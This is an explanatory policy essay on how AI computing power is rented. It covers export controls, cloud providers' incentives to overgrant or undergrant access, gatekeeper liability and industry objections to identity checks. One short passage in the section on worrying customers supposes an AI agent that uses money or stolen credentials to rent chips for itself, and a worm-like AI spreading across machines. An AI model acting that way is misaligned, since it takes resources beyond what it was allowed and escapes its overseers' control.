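# Cloud providers' profit incentives and whether regulators should decide who gets access to AI computing power

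## How AI computing power is rented and who decides who gets it

Compute is the processing power that trains and runs AI systems. Most of it comes from specialized chips in large data centers. Training a model means adjusting its internal numbers on a huge body of data until it performs well. A company that wants to train a model, or run a finished one for millions of users, needs thousands of these chips working together. Few companies own that many, so most rent. Firms that rent out AI chips over a network are called compute providers. Some are general cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Others, called neoclouds, specialize in AI chips.

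*Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute. All of them except Meta are major cloud companies. OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading AI developers, own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A small number of cloud providers therefore have a large say in who can build advanced AI. They earn more when they rent out more compute, while other people would bear much of the damage a dangerous customer could do. People disagree about whether this leads providers to serve customers they should refuse, and about whether public authorities should set the rules for access instead.

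### From the chip maker to the customer

An AI chip usually passes through several companies before anyone trains a model on it, and each company can refuse to supply the next. The Wall Street Journal traced one such chain in November 2025. Aivres, a server builder in Silicon Valley, bought Blackwell chips from Nvidia, the largest seller of AI chips. PC Gamer's *A Wall Street Journal investigation claims to have tracked how 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips made their way to China* reports that Inspur, a Chinese firm on the US trade blacklist since 2023, owns a third of Aivres's parent company. Aivres sold 32 racks of servers, with 72 chips in each rack, to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison for about $100 million. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, used the servers remotely.

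Nvidia, at the top of this chain, can refuse to supply a server builder or tell the builder whom to refuse. In November 2026 the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told server builders to refuse some buyers. According to The Jakarta Post's *Nvidia halts chip shipments to Southeast Asia* (2026), server builders including Dell and Supermicro told buyers in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia that Nvidia would not let their orders ship. Reuters could not immediately verify the report, and the halt may be temporary. If the report is right, Nvidia refused buyers based on their country, without distinguishing a data center full of Chinese customers from one with none. Nvidia would have trouble making that distinction alone. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* points out that a chip maker's immediate customer can be a server assembler rather than the company that will run the chips.

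A server builder can refuse to sell to a data center operator, but Aivres had good reason to sell to Indosat. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs*, Indosat bought nothing until it had a customer lined up, and Aivres had found that customer.

"Data center operator" can mean several firms at once. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, allowed for this when it reorganized a licensing program in January 2025. Different companies might own the building, guard it, own the servers, control who can log in, and use the compute. In co-location, the building's owner leases out space, power and cooling for other people's servers. The owner can end the lease, but that is a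 clumsy way to stop one bad customer because it also cuts off everyone else on the same servers.

The cloud company, which controls the servers and sells access to them, can choose most precisely who uses them because it decides account by account. It can also reverse a decision, since a rental, unlike a one-time chip sale, runs from hour to hour and the provider can cut it off.

Sometimes the user rents from a reseller rather than directly from the cloud company that supplies the compute. Microsoft, for example, rents some compute from neoclouds and rents it out to its own customers. The neocloud may then know only that Microsoft is its tenant, so Microsoft would have to be the one to refuse the actual user. Lenders also influence who gets compute. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*, banks stopped extending $500 million in credit to Aolani after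 the reported halt in shipments. Aolani is a Singapore cloud company with a contract to supply ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok.

### How much the provider sees

Customers can rent at three levels, and the provider learns more at each.

| Level of service | What the customer rents | What the provider sees |
|---|---|---|
| Bare infrastructure | Machines, on which the customer runs its own software | Who pays, which chips, how many and for how long; often power draw and network traffic; normally not the code or the data |
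| Managed platform | Machines plus the provider's software for setting up and running jobs | All of that, and usually what kind of job is running and with which tools |
| Finished software | Use of an AI model that the provider has already installed | The customer's requests and the model's answers, both of which pass through the provider's systems |

Most of the argument about access concerns bare infrastructure, because customers who want to train their own large models need the machines themselves. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest technical study of what compute providers could do for regulators, covers bare infrastructure and some managed platforms but not finished software.

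Bare infrastructure comes in two forms. With virtual servers, the provider keeps a layer of its own software between the customer and the hardware, which it can use to manage the machine and take measurements. With "bare metal", the customer is responsible for all the software on the machine, and the provider controls only the network around it. Large AI customers often have whole servers to themselves, so they can use either form.

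Custom and contract partly limit what providers see. Heim and colleagues report that providers will not look at customer data without permission unless they must do so to keep the cluster healthy or to comply with the law. Tan (2026) writes in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* that cloud companies have the technical means to monitor what customers run but generally say they do not, partly for privacy. A law could therefore change how much providers look at, though how much they would learn from it is a harder question.

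### Writing the rule, applying it and enforcing it

"Who decides who gets compute?" runs together three separate jobs.

Both BIS and cloud companies write rules on access to computing power. BIS does so by issuing export regulations. A cloud company does so when it drafts terms of service that forbid certain uses or decides not to sell in certain countries.

To apply the rule, someone has to identify the customer and judge whether the rule covers it. A provider can do this through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which verify the customer's identity, its owners and, in stricter versions, what it wants the service for. A public authority does the same when it reviews a license application.

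The last job is technical enforcement, which includes capping how many chips an account can use, watching for signs of forbidden activity, and shutting the account down. This falls most naturally to whoever runs the machines. Heim and colleagues rate closing an account as highly feasible and note that providers already do it widely. Providers cannot currently stop one particular model while leaving the rest of a customer's work alone unless they look at the customer's code or data. A public authority could enforce the rules by running a national computing facility itself or by sending inspectors into private ones.

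Other industries divide the work in much the same way. Governments write the rules on passenger identity and money laundering, and airlines and banks enforce them by turning away travelers and freezing transfers. This division works less well when one company is both provider and customer. Google, for example, trains its own models in its own data centers, and a company in that position has little reason to report itself. Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower protection or direct inspection for such cases.

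A person can consistently want a public authority to write the rule and a private company to do everything else. Much of the disagreement is about which of these jobs should move from one to the other.

### Measuring compute

A rule that depends on the amount of compute needs a unit. BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP, which describes how fast a chip can work:

TPP = 2 × peak multiply-and-add steps per second (in trillions) × bits in each number

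The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. Nvidia's H100 chip, the industry's common standard for comparison, has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Dividing by 16 bits gives about 990 trillion operations a second, or roughly 10^15. "Aggregate TPP" is the sum over all the chips in a group. The BIS rule on remote access, which took effect in November 2026, sets a threshold of 12 million aggregate TPP, equal to 758 H100s.

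Researchers more often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second, divides it by the H100's figure and multiplies by the number of chips. INF Tech's 2,304 Blackwell chips come to about 5,200 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's median estimate is that OpenAI had access to 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

Both units measure speed. The total work that goes into training a model also depends on how long the chips run and how busy they are:

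training compute = number of chips × peak speed of each × share of peak achieved × time

The third term is there because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another. For example, 10,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10^25 operations if they ran at 40 percent of peak for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds. A 2023 presidential order, since revoked, required American developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations. A developer would need about 32,000 H100s running at the same rate to reach that figure in 90 days.

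Tan judges that INF Tech's cluster was big enough to fine-tune a frontier model (adjust one already trained by someone else) but orders of magnitude too small to train a new one. That is fair when the cluster is compared with OpenAI's fleet, but less so when it is measured by the formula. On the same assumptions, the cluster could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 operations in 90 days, a sixth of the 2023 reporting threshold, and a customer could rent it for longer. A customer with 700 H100s for two years can do more training than one with 7,000 for two months, though a threshold set in TPP would catch only the second.

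### The customers people worry about

Governments worry most about customers who are the armed forces of rival states, or AI companies whose work might reach those forces or overtake American firms. They worry next about criminals and terrorists, such as a group that rents machines to run cyberattacks. Their third worry is developers who obey the law and are open about who they are, but who train or release a dangerous system without adequate safeguards, a risk that providers can't detect by checking a customer's identity.

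The last worry is that the customer might be an AI agent that uses money or stolen credentials to open an account and rent chips for itself. Heim and colleagues list a related case, a "computer worm-like AI system" that spreads from machine to machine, among the things a provider might have to shut down.

Nearly all the documented cases concern Chinese companies, most of them ordinary commercial firms. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers, Tan writes, and Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud provider $1.2 billion to use 15,000 chips. Tan also counts at least eleven Chinese entities with links to the state that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in third countries. Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, signed a $150 million contract for Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia and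 agreed to pay about half upfront, compared with the typical 15 percent. It reportedly dropped the deal after the November 2026 rule, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). These cases show strong demand and willing sellers, but they provide little evidence about how providers treat criminals or reckless developers, and none about AI agents.

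### Chips, rentals and three positions

In October 2022 the United States began restricting exports of the most advanced AI chips to China. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, explained in 2023 that the controls covered shipping chips but not renting them out. A rule in October 2023 extended the controls to chips sent to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but did not make clear whether renting chips to such an entity counted. Since 19 November 2026 sellers have needed a license to supply chips to foreign data centers that rent more than a set amount of compute to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries. BIS, the US export-control agency, now maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals, which lawyers contest.

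Three positions compete over what should happen instead of, or on top of, these controls.

The first is that providers decide. Cloud companies write their own terms, choose their own customers and answer for the results under ordinary law.

The second is that regulators decide who may have how much compute and for what, and providers enforce those rules by checking identities, limiting and monitoring usage, and cutting off access. Heim and colleagues argue for a version of this, limited to the few customers who use enough compute to build the most capable models.

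The third is broad denial, which means refusing to sell or rent chips to any customer in or controlled from a listed country, whatever the use. Tan reports that supporters find it illogical to forbid the sale of a chip and then let the same buyer use it over the internet. Policy can combine the last two approaches. The November 2026 rule selects customers by where they are headquartered, as broad denial would, but it applies only above a threshold of compute and leaves BIS to judge license applications case by case.

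## Why profit can lead a provider to grant too much access

Leaving access decisions to providers works well if self-interest leads them to serve roughly the customers the public would want them to serve. The main reason to doubt that it will is that the provider collects the rent while other people bear most of any damage. Simple arithmetic helps show when this leads to bad decisions.

### Two tests for the same customer

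Suppose a customer asks for a large block of compute. Let m be the provider's margin, meaning what it earns from the rental after the cost of serving that customer. Let q be the chance that an authority later penalizes the provider for the rental, and F the size of the penalty. A provider that cares only about money grants access when

m > q × F

The public has more to count. Let b be the customer's benefit beyond the price it pays, p the chance that the customer causes serious harm, and H the cost of that harm to other people. Granting access does more good than harm when

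m + b > p × H

The public's test leaves out the penalty because it only moves money from the provider to the state. Overgranting happens when a rental passes the provider's test but fails the public's. Undergranting happens when the provider refuses, or prices out, a customer whose access would do more good than harm.

Here is an invented example. The margin is $200 million and the customer's benefit $300 million. There is a 2 percent chance of $50 billion in harm, and a 10 percent chance that an authority fines the provider $500 million. (The fine is likelier than the harm because an authority can punish a forbidden rental that hurts nobody.)

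| | Gain from granting | Expected cost | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | $200 million | 10% of $500 million = $50 million | $150 million ahead |
| Society | $200 million + $300 million = $500 million | 2% of $50 billion = $1 billion | $500 million behind |

The provider grants access that society should refuse. Doubling the fine to $1 billion would not change its decision, because the expected fine would be only $100 million. The provider would refuse access only if the fine exceeded m ÷ q, which is $2 billion here.

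This result depends mostly on p and H, and nobody knows either of them well. If the chance of harm were half a percent, the expected harm would be $250 million and society should want the provider to serve the customer. The provider would serve the customer either way, because its test includes neither p nor H. The argument therefore gives a reason to expect that a provider acting on profit alone will make little effort to tell good rentals from bad ones, unless its penalties depend on the harm. It doesn't prove that any particular rental is a mistake.

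In *Foundations for Platform Liability*, Spier and Van Loo (2025) accept that market pressure gives an online platform reason to keep its own users safe, since users who get hurt may leave. But they argue that the platform has too little reason to protect bystanders, who face the same danger whether or not they use it. The victims of a dangerous compute customer would mostly be bystanders. For example, a hospital that loses its records in a cyberattack can't stop buying from the attacker's cloud provider if it was never a customer there.

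### What widens the gap

A provider has to pay for chips and buildings before the first customer arrives. CoreWeave, a large American neocloud, took in $3.66 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (CoreWeave, 2026). Its adjusted earnings before interest, taxes and depreciation (the declining value of its equipment) were 62 percent of revenue, while its operating income, which subtracts depreciation, was 6 percent. Most of the difference is the cost of hardware that the company has already bought and can't return. Renting out a server that would otherwise stand idle therefore adds a margin much closer to 62 cents on the dollar than to 6, and the provider weighs that margin against the penalty.

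Debt adds to the pressure. CoreWeave paid $846 million in net interest that quarter, about four times its operating income, and lost $709 million overall. Gulf News' *CoreWeave Q3 revenue surges 168%, raises 2026 forecast* (2026) puts its debt near $47 billion. According to RTTNews' *CoreWeave Reports Wider Q3 Net Loss* (2026), the company expects to pay over $1 billion in interest in the fourth quarter. At the third-quarter rate, interest is about $9 million a day, so the margin on the invented customer would cover three weeks of interest.

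A signed contract is also worth more to a provider than its profit margin, because the provider can borrow against it. CoreWeave lists "financing backed by customer contracts" among its sources of money, and expects about $9 billion in customer prepayments and deposits within three months. A customer who signs for years and pays early helps the provider borrow and build. Customers whom other providers have refused have good reason to offer such terms, as Moonshot did when it agreed to pay about half of its Indonesian contract upfront.

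A long contract is also expensive to end. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) favors renting chips over selling them, partly because the provider can vet users and stop forbidden work, and partly because rent keeps coming in. These two advantages conflict, because a provider that grows suspicious six months into a three-year contract has to give up thirty months of rent to act on its suspicion. It may also have to find another customer to satisfy its lenders.

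CoreWeave is an extreme case. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have other large businesses that can help pay for their data centers, so they depend less on any one customer. Even CoreWeave had a backlog of $132.5 billion in contracted and expected revenue at the end of September, about ten times what it expects to earn in 2026, so it isn't desperate for doubtful customers. The pressure to accept them is probably greatest at smaller neoclouds that have borrowed to build and have not yet rented out all their machines.

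Competition creates a separate problem that would remain even if providers were conscientious. Suppose a rival is 90 percent likely to serve the hypothetical customer if the first provider refuses. Refusing then averts only a tenth of the expected harm, or $100 million, and costs the provider $150 million after allowing for the expected fine. A provider that counted harm to strangers as its own loss would still grant access, even though the providers collectively ought to refuse. Each can truthfully say that its own refusal would have made little difference. A common rule removes that excuse, at least among the providers it covers.

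Resellers widen the gap by lowering q. If the provider knows only the reseller, an authority will find it harder to discover the rental or to show that the provider did anything wrong. If a reseller cuts the chance of a penalty from 10 percent to 2 percent, the penalty needed to change the provider's choice rises from $2 billion to $10 billion. Even without a reseller, q may be low. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, published in Issues in Science and Technology in spring 2026, pointed out that American cloud providers had no binding duty to verify their customers. It also noted that one Chinese university's use of restricted chips through Amazon came to light only because Reuters journalists read Chinese procurement documents.

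Sales commissions may also encourage providers to grant too much access. If sales staff earn commission on volume, they collect it soon after the customer signs, while any penalty comes years later and falls on the company. A rental could therefore benefit everyone who arranged it but hurt the company. This is a guess about how the firms work, and it would be wrong for a provider whose compliance staff can veto a sale.

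### When customers queue

In the model so far, machines sit empty when a provider refuses a customer. In 2026, another customer would often have taken them at once. CoreWeave's chief executive told analysts in November that the company could sell all its capacity to waiting buyers but was holding some back, Gulf News reports, and rents for older Nvidia chips had risen by 30 to 50 percent in a quarter. International Business Times' *CoreWeave Stock Soars Nearly 20% After Blowout Third Quarter* (2026) adds that CoreWeave raised prices across its products by 25 percent in July and by another 10 percent later in the quarter.

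When another customer is waiting for the same chips, refusing one customer costs the provider only the difference between their margins. If the next customer in line would bring a margin of $190 million, turning down the hypothetical customer costs $10 million. The expected fine of $50 million is larger, so the provider refuses. The fine needed to deter the provider falls from $2 billion to $100 million.

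This is a serious objection to the claim that providers will take anyone who pays, and it probably explains why a provider with a queue can be selective. But it depends on the doubtful customer paying about as much as the others. A customer with few alternatives may bid more, and if it offers $100 million more than the next in line, it again passes the provider's test.

An unbuilt data center also has no queue of customers. Indosat bought its Blackwell servers only after it had found a tenant, and an operator in that position would have to give up the whole project if it refused the tenant. The shortage of computing power may not last. CoreWeave's shares fell about 42 percent in the month before its November results, partly on worries about slowing AI investment, according to International Business Times. If demand slowed, providers would have idle machines and large debts at the same time,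 and their incentive to grant too much access would be much stronger than it is now.

### Reputation and the threat of new rules

A provider that grants too much access can damage its reputation as well as incur a fine. *Should We Trust the Gatekeepers* (Ganuza and Gómez, 2005) describes a decades-long debate among scholars of auditing, some of whom hold that large audit firms have spent so much on their reputations that they need no further threat to make them careful.

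The opinions of governments and chip suppliers probably matter most to a compute provider. Other tenants care about price and reliability, and may not know who else rents in the same building. But a provider that loses its supply of Nvidia chips, or its government's trust, could lose most of its business. CoreWeave's shares were worth about $31.6 billion in November 2026. If a rental carried even a 1 percent chance of destroying that value, the expected loss would be $316 million, which is more than the hypothetical margin of $200 million and would be enough to deter the provider without a fine.

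Like fines, the threat to a provider's reputation works only if somebody finds out. The penalty is also limited, because shareholders cannot lose more than their company is worth, and the harm in the example is $50 billion. A provider close to bankruptcy has even less to lose, so the debt that makes it want the contract also makes punishment less of a deterrent.

The prospect of new regulation also gives providers some reason to be careful, but each has an incentive to leave that caution to the others. A provider that accepts a questionable customer keeps all the profit, while the stricter rules that follow a scandal apply to the whole industry. The threat of regulation should matter most to the largest companies, which would bear the largest share of the cost.

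### Turning away customers who should get in

Profit also leads providers to refuse customers they should serve. Checking who a customer is, who owns it and what it wants costs money, even when the order is small. In another invented case, a check costs $10,000 and a university group would bring the provider a margin of $4,000. The provider refuses, or sets a minimum order that the group can't afford. Yet the work would be worth $50,000 to the group and would put almost nobody at risk.

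Heavier penalties make this worse, since a provider worried about them will check more thoroughly or reject anyone it can't clear quickly. This is a good reason to exempt small customers. Heim and colleagues would aim their measures at customers whose workloads cost tens to hundreds of millions of dollars or more, and a thorough check costs little compared with an order of that size.

Large customers can lose out for a different reason: the provider competes with them. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* describes the largest cloud companies as supplying, competing with and investing in their own customers, since they also sell AI models and applications. If renting to a rival developer would earn a provider $200 million but cost its own AI business $250 million in profit, the provider does better by refusing. But most of that $250 million would go to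 the rival, or to users through cheaper or better products, so it would not be a loss to the public.

Refusing a rival outright is the most visible way to disadvantage it, but a provider can also quote it a higher price or put it at the back of the queue. According to Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, the Federal Trade Commission, the US competition authority, found that the largest cloud companies gave scarce chips to large companies they had invested in ahead of smaller start-ups. That fits the worry about conflicts of interest, though a provider might also prefer big customers because they are cheaper to serve.

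A provider that owns a tenth of its customer also collects roughly a tenth of the customer's benefit, so it grants access when m + 0.1b > q × F. The stake makes it more willing to serve the customer, whether or not the customer is safe. Heim and colleagues note that Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google in Anthropic. Google and Amazon rent compute to Anthropic even though its models compete with their own, which counts against the simple view that providers shut out their rivals.

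Scarcity therefore makes providers less likely to grant too much access and more likely to grant too little. When customers are queuing for chips, a provider loses little revenue by refusing a dangerous one, but it also loses little by refusing a harmless start-up or a competitor. People are also less likely to notice undergranting, because refusing a start-up leaves no incident to investigate, whereas serving a dangerous customer may lead to a cyberattack. An authority that looks only at incidents will tend to conclude that providers are too lax.

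### Making the provider answer for its customers

One remedy is to make the provider pay when its customer does harm. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, called this gatekeeper liability, which penalizes private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer. Accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud are the standard examples. A compute provider fits the description because it can refuse to rent out its machines.

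The law normally punishes the wrongdoer, who can prevent the harm most easily. *Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) presents a formal model in which platform liability is unnecessary if the harmful firms are fully liable and can pay for the harm they cause. If those firms can't pay in full, making the platform liable for the remainder gives it a reason to raise prices and to invest in auditing them. The compute customers that governments fear most are hard to hold liable. A terrorist group will not pay damages, a developer in Shanghai may ignore an American court, and almost no start-up could pay for $50 billion in harm. The case for also holding the cloud provider liable is weak when a wealthy domestic company causes a modest loss.

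The provider must also be able to prevent the misconduct at reasonable cost. Hamdani (2002) argues in *Who's Liable for Cyberwrongs* that for internet service providers, which can easily cut a user off, this depends on how well they can distinguish legitimate activity from illegitimate. Compute providers are in a similar position, because they may struggle to tell a dangerous training run from a harmless one.

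For the threat of refusal to deter misuse, losing access must also hurt the customer. Wan's *Monopolistic Gatekeepers' Vicarious Liability for Copyright Infringement* describes how a company with market power over an essential service can deter wrongdoers by threatening to exclude them, even if it can't supervise what they do. A single neocloud doesn't have this power, because its customers can go elsewhere. The few companies that own most of the world's AI compute might have it if the same rule applied to all of them and to the firms that resell their capacity.

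A badly designed penalty can discourage providers from looking for misuse. Kraakman (1998), in *Vicarious and Corporate Civil Liability*, reviews work on employers who are automatically liable for their employees' wrongs. Monitoring staff prevents some misconduct, but it also produces evidence that a court can use against the employer, who may decide that it is safer not to know. A provider that is liable only for what it knew has the same reason to avoid finding out. In Ganuza and Gómez's model of auditors and lawyers, the gatekeeper can't forge what it saw but can pretend that it saw nothing. They conclude that liability should depend on whether the gatekeeper met a general standard of care, not on what it noticed. For compute, that would mean prescribing certain checks for every customer above a certain size and penalizing any provider that skipped them, whatever it claims to have known.

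The size of the penalty is another problem. Hamdani sets out the textbook answer, which is to make the expected penalty equal to the harm. In the invented example, where the expected harm is $1 billion and the chance of a penalty is 10 percent, the fine would be $10 billion.

Hamdani's main point is that this rule goes wrong for third parties such as the provider, because they bear the whole risk and receive only part of the benefit. If the customer's benefit were $900 million and the other numbers stayed the same, the total gain of $1.1 billion would exceed the expected harm of $1 billion, so society would be better off if the customer were served. But the provider would compare its $200 million margin with an expected fine of $1 billion and refuse. His own example is Yale University, which blocked the music-sharing service Napster soon after the band Metallica sued the university in 2000.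 Yale lost little by blocking it, but its students could no longer use the service.

To get the provider's choice right, the expected fine has to equal the harm minus the customer's benefit:

F = (p × H − b) ÷ q

That comes to $1 billion for the customer with the large benefit, whom the provider would then serve, and $7 billion for the original customer, whom it would refuse. No authority could work this out for each customer, because it would need to know p, H and b for every one.

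Bargaining could partly solve this problem. A customer with a $900 million benefit could offer the provider an extra $850 million to take on the risk, and each would still be $50 million ahead. Such a deal is more realistic for a leading AI developer, which negotiates its own contracts, than for a household with an internet subscription. However, a start-up can't pay in advance out of profits it hopes to make later, and if much of the benefit goes to the people who eventually use the model, nobody in the negotiation will pay on their behalf.

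Hamdani's alternative is for the state to decide how much checking is enough. A court can do this afterward by asking whether the provider took reasonable care, or a regulator can list the required checks in advance. A provider that meets the standard isn't liable, so it has no reason to turn away useful customers for fear of liability. But the court or regulator has to know what good checking looks like and what it costs, and regulators have skewed incentives of their own.

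A milder version mainly requires gatekeepers to report their suspicions. Tuch (2017), in *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability*, examines such a proposal for lawyers and investment banks, modeled on money-laundering rules. The gatekeeper tells a regulator about suspicious clients and receives immunity if it acts in good faith. This suits an industry in which a chip maker, a data center owner and a reseller may each have only part of the relevant information, because a single regulator could combine it. Tuch finds the immunity hard to get right. Broad immunity gives a provider less reason to keep checking after it has filed a report, while under narrow immunity the report may serve as proof that the provider had been warned.

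Tuch still supports the proposal, but doubts that gatekeeper liability is easy to justify in general, because its defenders must show that it adds enough to direct liability to be worth the cost. This is easier to show for compute than for corporate fraud. In fraud cases, courts can usually reach the company and its managers, but direct liability has little effect on a foreign military laboratory. The case for involving the provider therefore depends mostly on whether it can recognize such a customer.

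## The case for leaving access decisions with providers

Cloud companies argue that they catch dangerous customers by watching what accounts do, and that asking who owns the accounts adds little. They made this case most fully after the U.S. Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large AI models. The proposal drew nearly 500 comments, Friedman reported in the trade publication Inside Cybersecurity. Trade associations wanted providers to keep their discretion. Civil-liberties groups mostly wanted the government to collect less data, a narrower aim that still led them to oppose many of the same clauses.

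### Watching accounts instead of checking identities

CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, and ten other groups signed a joint letter saying that their members already set conditions for opening an account, assess risk from how customers use their accounts, and stop suspicious activity (CCIA, 2024).

Speed is a large part of the argument. Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, cited the security firm CrowdStrike's finding that attackers in 2023 took an average of 62 minutes, and as little as two, to spread beyond the first machine they broke into. A provider watching its own network can close an account in that time, but an agency that reviews applications can't.

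The associations also expected identity checks to miss criminals, who are "unlikely to provide legitimate identifying information". They relied on a 2023 report from the President's National Security Telecommunications Advisory Committee, whose members come from industry. The committee concluded that such checks would probably not reduce foreign attackers' abuse of American infrastructure. *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) repeated the committee's warning that the trade in stolen identities would grow to meet demand.

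These are good arguments about hackers, who may need only a few servers for a few days, but they are weaker for a company that wants thousands of chips for a year. Such a company can hide its owners behind shell companies, as Tan notes, but it has to keep up the deception through months of negotiation and payment. Even BSA (2024), a software trade group whose members include Microsoft and Oracle, accepted that know-your-customer rules "can play an important role" if they focus on the most capable models. CSET urged Commerce to go ahead with the identity checks and refine them with the providers' help.

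The providers' confidence in their own monitoring is also hard to reconcile with what they told Commerce about AI. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which mainly represents small and medium-sized companies, wrote that providers have "no way of knowing" when a customer is training an AI model. BSA added that contracts often bar providers from looking at customers' data, and that providers can't see into a reseller's business. The monitoring may still work as providers claim, since software can detect an attack on other computers without revealing what a customer is training. But such monitoring helps least with reckless developers and military laboratories, which may never attack anyone from the rented machines.

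Speed is a reason for providers to enforce the rule, but a regulator could still write it.

### Ordinary users and their records

A provider can't tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2024), a civil-liberties group that supported the proposal's goal, noted that foreign visitors can get American driver's licenses, so a license wouldn't prove that a customer was a citizen or permanent resident. Customers might have to produce a passport or green card, and the group expected many providers to keep copies to show auditors. For foreign customers, providers would have to keep payment card numbers, internet addresses and the time of every login for two years after the account closed or was last active.

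Journalists and dissidents have particular reason to fear such records. The Global Network Initiative's *GNI Comment on BIS Proposal Regarding Infrastructure as a Service* (2024) warned that governments would demand them and hackers would try to steal them. CCIA expected other governments to copy the rule and use it against human rights workers. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition said that people under repressive governments who rely on private file storage might give it up, or lose it because they could not prove who they were. The Consumer Choice Center argued that police can already get customer records with a warrant.

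The Center for Democracy & Technology concluded that automatic reports on foreign AI developers would also force providers to break the Stored Communications Act of 1986. The Act stops companies that offer computing to the public from giving customer records to the government without a subpoena, court order or warrant, with narrow exceptions such as emergencies.

The privacy argument is strongest for small accounts. An identity check may do considerable harm to a person renting one web server, with almost no benefit to the public. A company renting thousands of chips has usually signed a contract in its own name, and people who need anonymity for their safety, such as dissidents, rarely train frontier models. Requiring checks only above a compute threshold would therefore answer most of the privacy objection.

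Covering only large customers wouldn't settle the legal problem, because the Act protects their records too. To get around this, BSA suggested that foreign customers using more than about 10^26 operations report themselves to the government, with the provider only confirming that they had done so. This depends on customers' honesty, and the threshold is so high that INF Tech's cluster would take about a year and a half to reach it. Congress could also amend the Act to allow a lower threshold and reports from providers.

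### What checks cost, and who pays

Commerce estimated that each identity check would take 20 minutes and cost $39, and that a provider would open between 100 and 1,000 affected accounts a year. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition answered with a survey of banks, which spent $500 to $4,500 and 31 to 210 days on each customer review. For a provider with 1,000 new accounts a year, the checks would cost $39,000 by Commerce's estimate and up to $4.5 million at the banks' rates. One of the coalition's members estimated that a smaller company would also need over $1 million and at least a year of engineering to set up the system. CCIA warned that providers would withdraw free security services that small businesses and civil-society groups use.

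Bank reviews are a better guide to the cost of checking a company that wants a large cluster than to the cost of checking a blogger. For such a company the cost hardly matters, since $4,500 is 0.003 percent of Moonshot's $150 million contract. Delay could matter more, because the provider would earn nothing from chips reserved for a customer during a seven-month review. BSA wanted customers to start work while the provider was still checking them. That is reasonable for small customers but risky for large ones, who could finish training a model before the review ended.

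Voci asked for lighter duties for smaller providers. This would help a web-hosting company, but it might also exempt the small neoclouds that most need customers. Basing the exemption on the size of the customer's order would protect the web host without exempting those neoclouds. Voci also conceded that small providers may avoid looking for malicious activity because of legal and reputational worries. He was arguing that they need more support, but this is also a reason to doubt that they will use their discretion well.

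### Where refused customers might go

Friedman (2024), in *Amazon Web Services raises concerns over Commerce Dept. proposal*, reported that Amazon's cloud division warned the rule would undermine national security by "potentially driving customers to foreign cloud infrastructure providers". Voci feared that Chinese clouds, which he accused of selling below cost, would gain most. Some allies were also uneasy. Allison and Triolo (2024), in *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*, described a report in which French AI experts told President Macron that the American plans could "reinforce American dominance".

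How easily customers can leave a provider depends on what they rent. Web hosting and storage are available almost anywhere. Large AI clusters are scarcer, and Tan reports that Chinese providers have few domestic AI chips to offer abroad for now. The more immediate danger is that customers move to foreign companies that use Nvidia chips, like the Indonesian operator that served INF Tech. A rule covering only American providers would have encouraged such moves.

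This argument supports covering foreign data centers too, as the November 2026 rule does, more than it supports leaving the choice to each provider. But host countries object to American control over data centers on their soil, and owners who find the checks too expensive may buy Chinese chips when enough become available. As a solution, BSA proposed an international system in which developers report to their home governments, and those governments share the information.

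### American clouds abroad

Nvidia sees the spread of American hardware as a benefit in itself. TechRadar's *Nvidia reportedly tells data center customers to trim exposure* quotes a statement from Nvidia that American policy has long supported building infrastructure worldwide, "bringing prosperity, influence and jobs home". Marc Seal, who runs the AI company Sortium, argued in DC Journal that if American companies hold back, Huawei will build Southeast Asia's clouds, and that whoever builds them sets "the default stack for the next decade". Software, developers' skills and technical standards form around the first supplier's machines, so its customers find it expensive to switch later.

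Nvidia profits from every chip these clouds buy, but that doesn't make the argument wrong. The argument is more convincing for hardware than for AI models. Alibaba and ByteDance used Nvidia chips to train models that compete with American ones, so renting American hardware has not tied them to American AI.

Seal also assumes that clouds verify their users, log access and cut off anyone who breaks the rules, and he wants the government to fund auditors. This is closer to regulating access than to leaving it to providers. Nvidia has reportedly stopped leaving the choice to its customers and told foreign clouds to earn at least 51 percent of their revenue outside China.

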